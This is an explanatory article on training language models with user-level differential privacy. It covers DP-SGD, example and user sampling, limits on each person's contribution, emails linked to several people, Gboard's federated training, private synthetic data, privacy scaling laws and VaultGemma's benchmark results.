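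A private person's protection depends on how many units mention the fact. Suppose the developer protects each account or website with epsilon 1 and delta 10⁻⁸. If Ines's knee surgery comes up only in her sister's chatbot conversations, the guarantee covers it fully, even though Ines wrote none of them, because removing the sister's account removes the fact. If five relatives discuss the operation from their own accounts, epsilon rises to 5. For the newspaper profile on 30 websites, the formula gives no limit.

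## Training with a guarantee for each user

DP-SGD normally protects single examples. Developers have two ways to extend that protection to everything a user contributed. In example sampling, the training program draws examples at random and adds enough noise to hide all of one user's examples at once. In user sampling, it draws whole users at random and limits the combined effect of each user's examples.

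### DP-SGD line by line

Before training, the developer chooses a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, a learning rate η and a number of steps T. In each step, the program does the following:

1. It draws a batch by including every example independently with a small probability p.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. It measures each gradient's length, ‖g‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds C, the program multiplies the gradient by C/‖g‖, which shortens it to C and keeps its direction.
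4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds random noise to every entry of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
6. It divides the result by B, the expected batch size.
7. It multiplies this by η and subtracts it from the weights.

As a formula, with θ for the weights:

θ(new) = θ(old) − (η/B) · [Σ clip(g, C) + noise]

The noise is proportional to C because C is the most that one example can add to the sum. After choosing delta, the developer uses a program called a privacy accountant to calculate epsilon from σ, p and T. Random batches make epsilon smaller. If p is 1 percent, an example has no direct effect on about 99 percent of the steps, and an observer doesn't know which steps those are.

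### Example sampling

In example sampling, the developer cuts each user's data to at most k examples before training, then runs DP-SGD on what remains. The noise multiplier has to be larger than example-level privacy requires, because several examples from one user can push the weights in the same direction.

Suppose a model has two weights and the clipping limit C is 1. Three of Ines Moreau's forum posts land in the same batch, with gradients (5, 4), (3, 6) and (1, 2). Clipping shortens each gradient to a length of 1, but they point in similar directions, so their sum has a length of 2.94, almost three times what a single example can add. In general, a user with k posts in a batch can add up to kC.

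The general group privacy formula gives a guarantee for each user, but its epsilon rises very quickly with k when delta is held fixed. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) derived a much tighter calculation for DP-SGD, which accounts for how rarely one user's examples land in the same batch. With k at 10 and p at 1 percent, about 90.4 percent of batches contain none of the user's examples, 9.1 percent contain one and 0.4 percent contain more.

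The accountant compares two sequences of T random numbers. Each number in the first is noise with standard deviation σ, and each number in the second is the same kind of noise plus the number of the user's examples in the corresponding batch. Epsilon and delta describe how well an observer could tell the two sequences apart. This covers the worst case, in which all the user's gradients have length C and point in the same direction.

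Charles and colleagues calculated epsilon for 2,000 steps with p at 1 percent. Their epsilon grew almost in proportion to k, while the one from the general formula grew exponentially. At lower noise levels, the general formula gave no finite value once k was large enough. They also proved that no tighter bound can hold for every dataset and loss function. In the blog post *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) write that previous work had added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. Chua and colleagues had used the general formula in an earlier version of their study but switched to the tighter calculation.

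### User sampling

In user sampling, the program includes each user in a training step with a fixed probability. For each included user, it averages the gradients of some of that user's examples and clips the average to length C. It then sums the clipped averages, adds noise with standard deviation σC and divides by n, the expected number of users in a step.

Suppose n is 4 and C is 1, and the program draws Ines's forum account and three others. Her three posts have an average gradient of (3, 4).

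| Account | Average gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's forum account | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Account 2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Account 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| Account 4 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.2), and dividing by 4 gives (0.225, 0.05). Without Ines's account, the sum would be (0.3, −0.6). Because n is fixed in advance, the program would still divide by 4 and get (0.075, −0.15). The two results differ by (0.15, 0.2), which has a length of 0.25, or C/n.

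With clipping, no account can move the average by more than 0.25. Ines's would have moved it by 1.25 without clipping. The limit would still hold if her gradients were a hundred times larger, or if the program averaged 300 of her posts instead of three. Replacing her data with someone else's could move the average by up to 2C/n, because one contribution disappears and another takes its place.

If σ is 1, the noise on each weight also has a standard deviation of C/n, or 0.25, which would overwhelm the signal from such a small batch. With 4,096 users per step, the standard deviation falls to about 0.00024. But the program adds noise to every weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the model's size. For a model with 350 million weights, that length would be about 4.6, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1. Training can still work because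 the noise points in a different direction at each step and partly cancels out, while the useful part of the gradients builds up.

The privacy calculation is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD, with users in place of examples. The number of examples taken from each user doesn't affect epsilon, because the program clips the average afterwards. It can therefore pick different posts each time it draws Ines's account, and may eventually use all 300. A cap without noise needs a fixed selection to limit what the model trains on, but here clipping and noise limit the account's influence.

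### Which method works better

User sampling has the greatest advantage when each user's examples are varied. If 16 gradients of length 1 point in the same direction, their average has length 1. If they are all at right angles to one another, their average has length 1/√16, or 0.25, so the developer can reduce C, and therefore the noise, to a quarter. Charles and colleagues calculated the noise for both extremes. Example sampling had less noise in nearly all settings when a user's gradients pointed in the same direction, but user sampling often had less when they were at right angles, especially if epsilon was small or the computing budget was large.

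The researchers then fine-tuned a language model with 350 million parameters on two datasets. One contained 135.8 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The other, CC-News, contained about 708,000 news articles grouped by website, with each of the 8,759 web domains treated as a "user". Both methods computed the same number of gradients per step. The researchers had pretrained the model on C4 after removing near-copies of the fine-tuning data and every page from the same websites, because the model might otherwise have already learned some of the private text without any protection.

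Fine-tuning with either method gave better predictions than the pretrained model alone, but the researchers' descriptions of which method did better seem to conflict. In the abstract, Charles and colleagues write that user sampling is significantly better when a developer needs strong privacy or has a large computing budget. In the blog post, Ganesh and Charles write that user sampling usually did better, but that the exceptions, at least on CC-News, came when they wanted more privacy or used little computation.

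The paper's results support the abstract. On Stack Overflow, user sampling did at least as well as example sampling in every setting, and its advantage was largest when epsilon was small and the computing budget was large. On CC-News, it did better in many settings, especially with a small epsilon or a large budget. A simpler experiment on estimating averages showed the same pattern. The blog post is therefore right about small computing budgets but probably wrong about strong privacy. The post cites the paper under a different title, so a revised experiment might explain the difference, but the 2024 results clearly favor user sampling when epsilon is small.

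Charles and colleagues recalculated the noise for CC-News as if the dataset had 7,417, 74,170 or 741,700 users. Example sampling benefited more than user sampling from extra users, but less from extra computation. A developer with very many users and little computing power therefore has more reason to consider example sampling.

Chua and colleagues found only small differences between user sampling and example sampling when they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a model with about 125 million parameters, on the Enron emails. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was lower with user sampling by 0.20 at epsilon 0.5, 0.14 at epsilon 1, 0.03 at epsilon 3 and 0.19 at epsilon 8. These gains are too small to determine which method to use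 on their own. Example sampling is also easier to add to existing training software, because user sampling may require changes to how the software loads data.

The same team tested Asi and Liu's more elaborate form of user sampling, which is optimal in theory. It adds less noise when different users' average gradients are very close together. In most of the settings tested, it beat ordinary user sampling only when those gradients were within about a tenth of the clipping norm of one another. In the Enron emails and a dataset of book summaries, the distance was about equal to the clipping norm, so the method offered no benefit. Its theory assumes that all the data comes from one distribution, but real people write about different things.

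Neither study's epsilons would be valid for a real release. Both teams calculated privacy as if the program drew each batch independently at random, but their software shuffled the data and went through it in order, which can give weaker protection. For the main CC-News results, Charles and colleagues also assumed ten times as many users as the dataset contained. Both methods benefited from the same assumptions, so the comparison between them is still useful.

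### Choosing k when training adds noise

In example sampling, a larger k keeps more data but requires more noise. For simple averages of values between 0 and a known maximum, Rameshwar and Tandon (2025) solved this trade-off exactly in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*. They found the limit on each user that minimizes the worst-case distortion plus the expected noise.

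For single numbers, the best limit allows no user more total influence than the user whose rank by number of records is 2/ε. That is the second-largest contributor when ε is 1 and the twentieth-largest when ε is 0.1, so stronger privacy (a smaller ε) calls for a stricter limit. The formula can't set k for a language model, because the rank is also multiplied by the number of values in each record. With millions of weights, the rank would exceed the number of users.

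Charles and colleagues instead tried many values of k. The best k was around 128 for Stack Overflow, where the median user had 183 examples, and 16 for CC-News, where the median was also 16. The best k stayed reasonably close to the median across different epsilons and computing budgets, so they recommend setting k to the median number of examples per user. With that setting, at least half the users keep all their examples, while the largest Stack Overflow contributor loses nearly all of about 194,200. The developer can estimate the median with differential privacy, so that the choice of k reveals little about any one user.

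The Enron emails are a hard case for this rule, because the median sender has 2 emails and the most prolific has 5,049. Chua and colleagues tested three values of k with example sampling, choosing each sender's emails at random. The table gives the perplexity.

| Epsilon | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.67 | **34.26** | 35.23 |
| 3 | 32.01 | **30.92** | 31.45 |
| 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | **28.51** |
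| No noise | 23.00 | 19.88 | **19.53** |

With epsilon at 1 or 3, the model did best with a limit of 5 emails per sender. Allowing 10 gave it more varied text, but the additional noise outweighed the benefit. At epsilon 8, the noise was low enough that a limit of 10 worked slightly better, as it did without any noise.

The median rule would have chosen 2, the worst option in every row. The dataset has about 18,000 senders, so a cap of 2 keeps at most 15 percent of the emails. But this wasn't an entirely fair test of the rule, because when a sender had fewer than k emails, the program repeated some of them to reach k. Raising k therefore also gave extra weight to people who had written very little. On the book summaries, where each book counted as a unit and the median book had 28.5 examples, the best values were between 2 and 10, though the differences were small. The median is a reasonable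 starting point, but a developer with an unusual dataset shouldn't rely on it.

The choice of examples also affects performance. With k at 10 and epsilon at 1, keeping each sender's longest emails gave a perplexity of 34.95, compared with 35.23 for a random selection. For user sampling, the best approach was to join all of a sender's emails into one document and cut a random passage from it at each step.

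With user sampling, the developer has to divide a fixed number of gradient computations between drawing more users and taking more examples from each. On Stack Overflow, with epsilon at 4, it was better to increase the number of users to 512 before taking more than one example from each. Earlier experiments had used 1,000 users with 256 examples each. Charles and colleagues got a lower loss with about the same amount of computation by using 4,096 users with 64 examples each.

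In theory, too, adding users helps more than adding examples per user. Levy and colleagues showed that, for several learning tasks, the error that privacy adds is inversely proportional to the number of users, but only to the square root of the number of examples per user. Quadrupling the number of users therefore cuts this error to a quarter, while quadrupling the examples from each user only halves it.

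To avoid many compute-intensive trial runs, Charles and colleagues start with a small batch and keep doubling either the number of users or the number of examples per user. Each time, they use gradients from 128 randomly chosen users to estimate which choice would reduce the noise more. The results were close to the best settings they found by exhaustive testing. But these measurements use private data, and so does choosing C by trying several values on the dataset. Charles and colleagues call this way of choosing C common but non-private, and leave choosing it privately to other work.

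### Starting from better public data

A model that already writes good email needs to learn less from private messages. Developers therefore usually pretrain on public text, and the choice of that text can matter more than a moderate change in epsilon. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) tested DP-MixMin, which uses the private data to decide how much of each public dataset to include.

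They used about 80,000 sent emails from 148 Enron employees and 16 collections of public text. They trained a small language model on each collection, then used 30 percent of the private data to find the combination of small models that best predicted the emails, clipping the gradients and adding noise. The resulting weights set how much of each collection went into pretraining a larger model, GPT-2 Medium. They then fine-tuned its last layers on the remaining emails with user-level differential privacy. No employee's emails appeared in both parts, so the overall epsilon was the larger of the two stages' epsilons, not their sum.

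| Pretraining data | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of each collection | 19.88 | 19.18 | 18.24 |
| Proportions chosen by DP-MixMin | 16.78 | 16.44 | 15.71 |

The table again gives perplexity. The model using DP-MixMin did better at epsilon 1 than the model with equal proportions did at epsilon 5, even though it had fewer emails for fine-tuning. Results varied by roughly half a point to one point between runs, less than the gap between the methods. These results can't be compared directly with Chua and colleagues' figures, because the models and the selection of emails were different. The guarantee covers only the 148 employees, not the people whose writing appears in the public collections.

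### From phones to data centers

User sampling comes from federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays on people's devices. A server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone computes an update from its owner's data and sends back only that update, and the server averages the updates. Because the server receives one update per phone, clipping and protecting everything from that phone together is natural. McMahan and colleagues introduced such methods for language models in 2018, and Charles and colleagues point out that one of them is a special case of user sampling.

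Federated learning does not guarantee privacy by itself, since the finished model can still memorize what people typed. It also makes the privacy calculation harder. In a data center, the program can lower epsilon by drawing users at random, but a phone takes part only when it is available. Google therefore uses a family of methods called DP-FTRL, which don't depend on random sampling. The server adds noise that is correlated across steps, so part of the noise added at one step cancels noise from earlier steps. The privacy loss depends on how many times each phone takes part and how many steps pass between its contributions.

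Google has used this approach to train the models that suggest the next word in Gboard, its smartphone keyboard. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes twenty Gboard models trained with DP-FTRL and reports a plan to give all future Gboard language models differential privacy guarantees.

A newer Gboard system uses trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a server's hardware designed to hide data even from the server's operator. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) reports a live test of an English model on some of Gboard's users. Typing speed and the share of suggestions that people changed were about the same as with the existing model. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and the privacy loss was about a third as large.

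The paper gives the privacy loss as zCDP, a measure that is easy to add up over many training steps. The loss was 0.215 for the new model and 0.641 for the existing one. A standard formula converts a zCDP value ρ into an epsilon of at most ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)). The table shows the results for two values of δ.

| Gboard English model | zCDP | Epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Epsilon at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
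| Existing model | 0.641 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| New system | 0.215 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

A delta of 10⁻¹⁰ would suit a service with around a billion users. With an epsilon of 4.7, a worst-case observer could still go from 50 percent to about 99 percent certain that a particular phone took part, so the guarantee remains modest even after the improvement. It also applies per device, not per person.

Keyboard models are much smaller than chatbots. The data-center experiments above used models of at most 355 million parameters and applied user-level privacy only to fine-tuning, which needs far less computation than pretraining. Google's VaultGemma, a larger model pretrained with differential privacy, protects text sequences instead of users.

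### Private synthetic data

A developer can use differential privacy to produce artificial examples instead of using it to train the final model. A bank might use user-level DP-SGD to fine-tune a language model on customers' chats, have that model write a million invented conversations, and train a customer service assistant on those. The assistant's training needs no clipping or noise, because any use of the invented conversations keeps the original guarantee as long as it doesn't involve the real chats again.

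This lets developers read the data, share it with colleagues and train several models on it without increasing epsilon. But synthetic data isn't private by default. Ponomareva and colleagues call the opposite belief a common and dangerous misconception, because a generator trained without differential privacy can memorize real records and reproduce them.

They describe three main approaches for text. Fine-tuning the generator with differential privacy produces the best data when the developer has enough private examples and computing power. In private inference, the developer puts private examples in the generator's prompts without changing its weights. The program combines the predictions from many prompts and uses randomness to limit how much any one prompt affects the next word. In private evolution, an existing model writes candidate texts without seeing the private data. The program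 uses the real examples only to count how often each candidate is the closest match, adds noise to the counts, and has the model write variations on the candidates with the highest counts.

As in ordinary training, the bank would need to protect each customer rather than each conversation, so it would have to limit each customer's contribution before or during generation. It would also need to check what the base model was trained on, because the guarantee doesn't cover customer chats that the model had already memorized.

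Ponomareva and colleagues also recommend recording where each synthetic dataset came from. Otherwise, a developer who trains a model on two synthetic datasets might not know that both came from the same customers' chats and that their epsilons add up.

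## Examples that concern several people

When differential privacy is applied per sender, Alice's email wishing Bob a good recovery from surgery counts only as Alice's data. If Bob and nine colleagues, including Alice, all write about the operation, an epsilon of 1 for each sender gives, by group privacy, only a weaker guarantee for the fact that Bob had surgery, with an epsilon of 10.

Ganesh and colleagues link each email to its sender and all its recipients. A user's data then includes every email they sent or received, and the developer can limit and protect it as a whole. The links form a hypergraph, a network in which one connection can join any number of points, not just two. Here, each point is a user and each connection is an example.

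The usual form of user sampling doesn't work here, because an email linked to three users would be included in all three users' average gradients, and changing its text would alter all of them. The researchers therefore use example sampling, with a limit of k examples per user.

### What the guarantee hides

With these links, a developer can define neighboring datasets in three ways.

| Guarantee | Neighboring datasets differ in | What it hides about Bob |
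|---|---|---|
| Example-level | The text of one email | One message about his operation |
| Fixed-graph | The text of every email linked to one user | The text of everything he sent or received |
| Node-level | The presence of one user and every linked email | The same text, whether he was in the dataset at all, and whom he wrote to |

Ganesh and colleagues chose the fixed-graph guarantee. It lets a developer tell Bob that the model would be nearly the same if every email he sent or received had contained completely different text. The guarantee therefore covers facts repeated across his emails, such as his religion or politics, which example-level privacy barely protects.

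The fixed-graph guarantee doesn't hide the links. If Bob exchanged 40 emails with a cancer clinic, the guarantee protects what the emails said but not the fact that they exist. The researchers say developers should still keep the links confidential. Their training program uses the links only to choose which emails to keep, so the model could reveal them only indirectly. They think a realistic attack that exposes the links this way is unlikely, but leave the question open.

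### Five emails with a limit of two

The researchers illustrate the selection problem with five emails among four users, here called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan. Bob is linked to four of the emails, Carol to three, and Alice and Dan to two each. In the final dataset, no user may be linked to more than two emails.

The greedy method sorts the emails by the number of linked users, smallest first. It then goes through the list once and keeps each email unless that would put someone over the limit. The last four columns show how many emails each user has so far.

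| Email | Linked users | Decision | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, Bob | Keep | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Bob, Dan | Keep | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Bob, Carol | Drop | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Carol, Dan | Keep | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Alice, Bob, Carol | Drop | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

No method could keep more than three emails, because Bob is linked to all of them except email 5 and is limited to two. Other selections are just as large, including the paper's example of emails 1, 4 and 5. Alice was within her limit but loses email 2 because Bob was over his. This can't happen when each example belongs to only one user.

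The same five emails show why node-level privacy is harder to achieve. If Alice had never been in the dataset, emails 1 and 2 would not exist, and the greedy method would keep emails 3, 4 and 5. Email 4, which has nothing to do with Alice, would enter training only because she was absent. An observer who knew the other links and got the model to output email 4 could conclude that Alice's emails weren't in the data. In a large dataset, one person's absence could set off a long chain of such changes, and a node-level guarantee would have to hide all of them.

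Existing node-level methods for hypergraphs are far too slow for training generative models. Ganesh and colleagues note that even counting the connections privately means solving an optimization problem with a variable for each connection. Training would require a similar calculation for every weight at every step.

Node-level privacy is more practical for simpler data. In *Differentially Private Relational Learning with Entity-level Privacy Guarantees*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict links between pairs of texts, such as descriptions of products that people buy together. They first dropped links at random until no product had more than five. In one test, Llama 2 7B ranked the correct match first 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 35 percent after fine-tuning with an epsilon of 10, and 41 percent after fine-tuning without privacy. But each link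 joined exactly two items, and the models ranked matches instead of generating text, so the method doesn't transfer directly to a chatbot trained on group emails.

### Finding the largest permitted dataset

When each example belongs to one user, the developer can keep up to k examples from each user. When examples can belong to several users, finding the largest permitted dataset is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

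Ganesh and colleagues prove this by showing that the task includes a well-known hard problem called independent set, which is like finding the longest possible guest list with no two people who are feuding. Each guest represents an example, and each feud represents a user linked to both guests' examples. If each user may have only one example in the dataset, two feuding guests can't both be included, so the largest permitted dataset corresponds to the longest guest list. Even guaranteeing a result within a fixed factor of the best is NP-hard.

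The greedy method is fast by comparison, but it has to process the examples one after another. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that many computers can run at once. It works in rounds. In each one, users propose their highest-ranked examples, up to their remaining limit, and the program keeps an example only if every user linked to it has proposed it. By default, all users share one random ranking.

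If that ranking put the five emails in numerical order, the program would keep emails 1 and 2 in the first round. Alice and Bob would then have reached their limits, and Carol and Dan would agree on email 5 in the second round. The program would again keep three emails, but this time they would include the one with three users. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how many examples the method would keep in a real dataset.

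### Scientific abstracts and their authors

Ganesh and colleagues tested the greedy method on abstracts from arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers. They used about 1.7 million abstracts for training and linked each to all its authors. For limits of two and three abstracts per author, they also computed the best possible selection with an optimization program, but the program did not finish for higher limits.

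| Limit per author | Kept by greedy method | Best possible | Share kept by greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370,019 | 374,663 | 22% |
| 3 | 475,831 | 482,128 | 28% |

The greedy method kept almost 99 percent as many abstracts as the best selection, and using it raised the test loss by at most 0.25 percent. The limit itself removes much more data, since even the best selection would discard nearly four fifths of it with two abstracts per author.

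After the first pass, the greedy method can go through the list again and add second copies of abstracts whose authors are all still under the limit. With a limit of two, this raised the total to 442,902, and the larger dataset gave better results at every epsilon tested, from 4 to 64. The optimization program found an even larger selection of 462,001, but it contained only 231,335 different abstracts because the program used the remaining allowance for copies of single-author papers. Training on that selection gave worse results.

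The greedy method also favors papers with few authors, because it considers them first. To measure the effect, the researchers trained another model on a random selection of the same size, with the same noise but no limit per author. This model did noticeably better, with a difference in test loss about as large as the effect of dividing epsilon by 1.4 or more. A random selection of papers with more authors than the median did at least as well, so abstracts by larger teams seem more useful for training.

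The researchers tried to reduce this bias by alternating between papers with few authors and papers with many. The resulting selection was more balanced but smaller, so it needed more noise. On the abstracts, the largest selection always worked best despite its bias. In a separate test with artificial data and a simple classifier, some balancing helped.

For photographs, the bias could weaken the protection against imitation, because the greedy method would keep portraits before group pictures.

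These results come from BERT-Tiny, a very small model that fills in missing words. The researchers also calculated the noise as if their batches were 4 to 64 times larger than they were, so the epsilons describe a hypothetical larger training run. The counts of abstracts don't depend on either choice, and they show how much data a strict limit can exclude even when every example has a complete list of authors.

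### When nobody has listed the people

Most web text has no list of the people each example concerns. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) suggests protecting sentences, paragraphs, documents or users in large text collections, but only users correspond even roughly to people. *PIMENTO* (2026), which proposes converting text into a database before applying privacy rules, still describes free text as having no obvious unit to protect.

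Brown and colleagues argue that the problem comes from language itself, because people use it to talk about other people. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, Bob replies to ask about custody of her children, and he later tells Charlie about the divorce. Under a guarantee for each sender, only the first message counts as Alice's data. Linking messages to their recipients as well adds Bob's reply. But Alice neither sent nor received the message to Charlie, so it would not count as hers even under the fixed-graph guarantee.

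To include that message, the developer would have to work out whom it is about, which is difficult if Bob wrote only "she's getting a divorce". It is also hard to say where the secret ends. If the divorce is private, a later message that calls Alice single may be private too. Information can also need protection when many people know it, such as the number of a company credit card that hundreds of employees use. Brown and colleagues would ideally like a guarantee for each secret, but they doubt that anyone can define a secret's boundaries well enough to provide one.

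Ponomareva and colleagues reply that group privacy still offers some protection when attribution is imperfect. If a developer limits Bob to 10 examples but misses 5 others, Bob gets the weaker guarantee for 15. This helps only if few examples are missed, and nobody knows how many are missed in web data. But they concede that if many people paste the same confidential document into a chatbot, a guarantee for each user protects that document little better than a guarantee for each example.

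*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to protecting individual secrets. The developer lists the secrets and the examples that contain each one, and the method limits how likely an attacker is to reconstruct any of them. In a test on scientific abstracts, the researchers treated 100,000 uncommon words as secrets, each appearing in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. Choosing examples so that no secret appeared too often cut the necessary noise to about an eighth. The method is meant for companies that train on their own files. The researchers say that finding the secrets may be the hardest part. To protect Ines Moreau's knee surgery, a developer would first have to find her sister's five conversations about it.

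Language models could do some of the work of identifying the people in each text. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt for identifying and counting the different people in a text. But a limit per person also requires recognizing the same person across millions of texts, even when they go by different names or aren't named. For images, finding every face would not be enough, because, as Ponomareva and colleagues point out, a photograph of someone's kitchen can reveal private information about their home without showing a face.

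With perfect attribution, every document could count toward the limit of everyone it mentions, but a limit of 10 would then leave at most ten documents that mention the prime minister in the entire dataset. Removing the rest would also remove much of what they say about other people. Cohen-Addad and colleagues' method allows a different limit for each user, so a developer could set a higher one for public figures. Someone would have to decide who counts as a public figure, and those people would have a weaker guarantee.

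Developers can avoid much of this problem by using private data only when they know whom it involves. Ganesh and colleagues' method assumes data such as email, which records the sender and recipients. They suggest that where attribution is difficult, developers may have to assign each example to a single user. A company could pretrain a model on public text and fine-tune it on its email with a fixed-graph guarantee. The guarantee would cover the correspondents, but not outsiders they discuss or anyone in the pretraining data. According to King and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that their web data may contain personal information. Anthropic said it trained its models not to repeat such information, which limits what a model discloses but not what it learns.

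Brown and colleagues would also restrict the pretraining data. Developers would train shared models only on text that its authors intended for the public, and would use private text only to personalize a copy for the person it belongs to. They don't think individual consent can replace this rule, because everyone who shares a secret would have to agree to its use. Text doesn't qualify just because it is accessible online, since that would include leaked emails and addresses posted to harass people. But the rule depends on what the publisher intended. The newspaper meant its profile of Ines for the public, so all 30 copies could stay in the data even if she objected.

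## What the limits cost in capability

Deduplication usually does little harm to a model's capability, while a strict cap on each person's data can discard most of the training set. Differential privacy can keep every example, but the noise it adds makes each one harder to learn from. The loss in capability is greatest in pretraining, where a model acquires most of its knowledge.

### How noise changes the best way to train

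A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Without privacy limits, these are mainly the number of parameters and the amount of text. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) added epsilon and the number of people in the dataset, then looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of computation.

Their results depend on the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise that DP-SGD leaves in the average gradient. With batch size B and C = 1, it is σ/B for each weight. For a given batch size and number of steps, σ determines the privacy, while σ/B is a better guide to how well the model learns. If a developer doubles the batch and keeps σ the same, the noise in the average falls by half. A larger batch also includes each person more often, which raises epsilon, so the developer has to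 increase σ to keep epsilon the same. Over a wide range of batch sizes, that increase offsets only a small part of the reduction in noise.

Large batches don't have this advantage in ordinary training. Up to a certain batch size, a model learns about as much from 1,000 steps with 2,000 examples each as from 2,000 steps with 1,000 examples each.

Larger batches leave less computation for the model itself. McKenna and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

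6 · M · B · S · T

where M is the number of parameters, B the batch size, S the number of tokens per sequence and T the number of steps. If the developer makes the batch ten times larger and keeps everything else fixed, the model has to be a tenth of the size. A smaller model also gets less noise in total.

The researchers compared three ways to use 10¹⁹ operations to train a model on data from 10 million people. The first model had 335 million parameters, close to what ordinary scaling laws recommend, which left enough computation for only 1,295 examples per batch. It did very poorly at most values of epsilon. The other two models had 41 million parameters with batches of 15,879 examples and 4.5 million parameters with batches of 283,061. The best configuration depended on epsilon, and choosing it well gave about the same results as the best of these three with a fifth of the computation.

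With 10²² operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Private models also need far more text for their size. The usual recommendation is 20 training tokens per parameter, but for epsilons between 1 and 10, a good ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000. Even when the guarantee was weakened to an epsilon of 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection, the best ratio behaved more as it did at epsilon 1 than as it did without noise.

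### More people or a weaker guarantee

Extra computation eventually stops improving a private model. The table gives the loss at roughly that point for different numbers of people and values of epsilon.

| People in the dataset | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 16 | Epsilon 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
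| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

At epsilon 1, a model trained on a million people's data is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 361 equally likely tokens, compared with about four for a billion people. Training on data from ten times as many people lowers the loss about as much as multiplying epsilon by 16. For example, 10 million people at epsilon 4 give almost the same loss as 1 million at epsilon 64. The bottom row barely changes, perhaps partly because the largest model tested had only 778 million parameters.

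Each row corresponds to a number of people, not examples. McKenna and colleagues write that their calculations best describe a user-level guarantee in which each person supplies plenty of fresh text. The first row therefore applies to a developer with 100 million posts from a million users.

A developer who wants both strong privacy and a good model has an awkward incentive to collect data from more people. By one estimate, training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Collecting data from that many people would itself be a serious privacy risk.

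The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. All the models were versions of BERT, which fills in missing words instead of writing text. To save computation, the researchers trained them with batches of 1,024 and different amounts of noise, then calculated which larger batches and epsilons would give the same noise-batch ratio. When they checked this shortcut, small batches sometimes reached a lower loss than large ones at the same ratio, and the researchers could not explain why.

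### VaultGemma

In 2025, Google used these methods to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. According to Google Research's release announcement, *VaultGemma*, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The paper *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was built.

The researchers trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles used for Gemma 2 27B, an earlier Google model. They cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens, which left more computation for large batches. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61. The final loss was within 1 percent of the prediction from their own refined scaling law, which is good evidence that the approach works beyond the small BERT models.

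The large batch size greatly reduced the noise. If C was 1, the noise on each weight was about 0.0000012. Across a billion weights, the noise vector had a length of about 0.04, while the average of the clipped gradients could have a length of up to 1. With batches of 1,000 and the same noise multiplier, the noise vector would have had a length of about 19.

The program processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, or four passes through the data and 53,000 tokens per parameter. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation would be enough to train a model with about 50 billion parameters.

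The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with a version of GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
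| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |

VaultGemma did worst relative to Gemma 3 at recalling facts, though it also did badly on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA, which requires the model to supply a fact without a list of options, it scored little more than a quarter as high as Gemma 3. It kept 58 percent of Gemma 3's advantage over guessing on ARC-E, where guessing gets about 25 percent, and 80 percent on SIQA, where guessing gets about 33 percent.

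Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had different training data and a newer training method. Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

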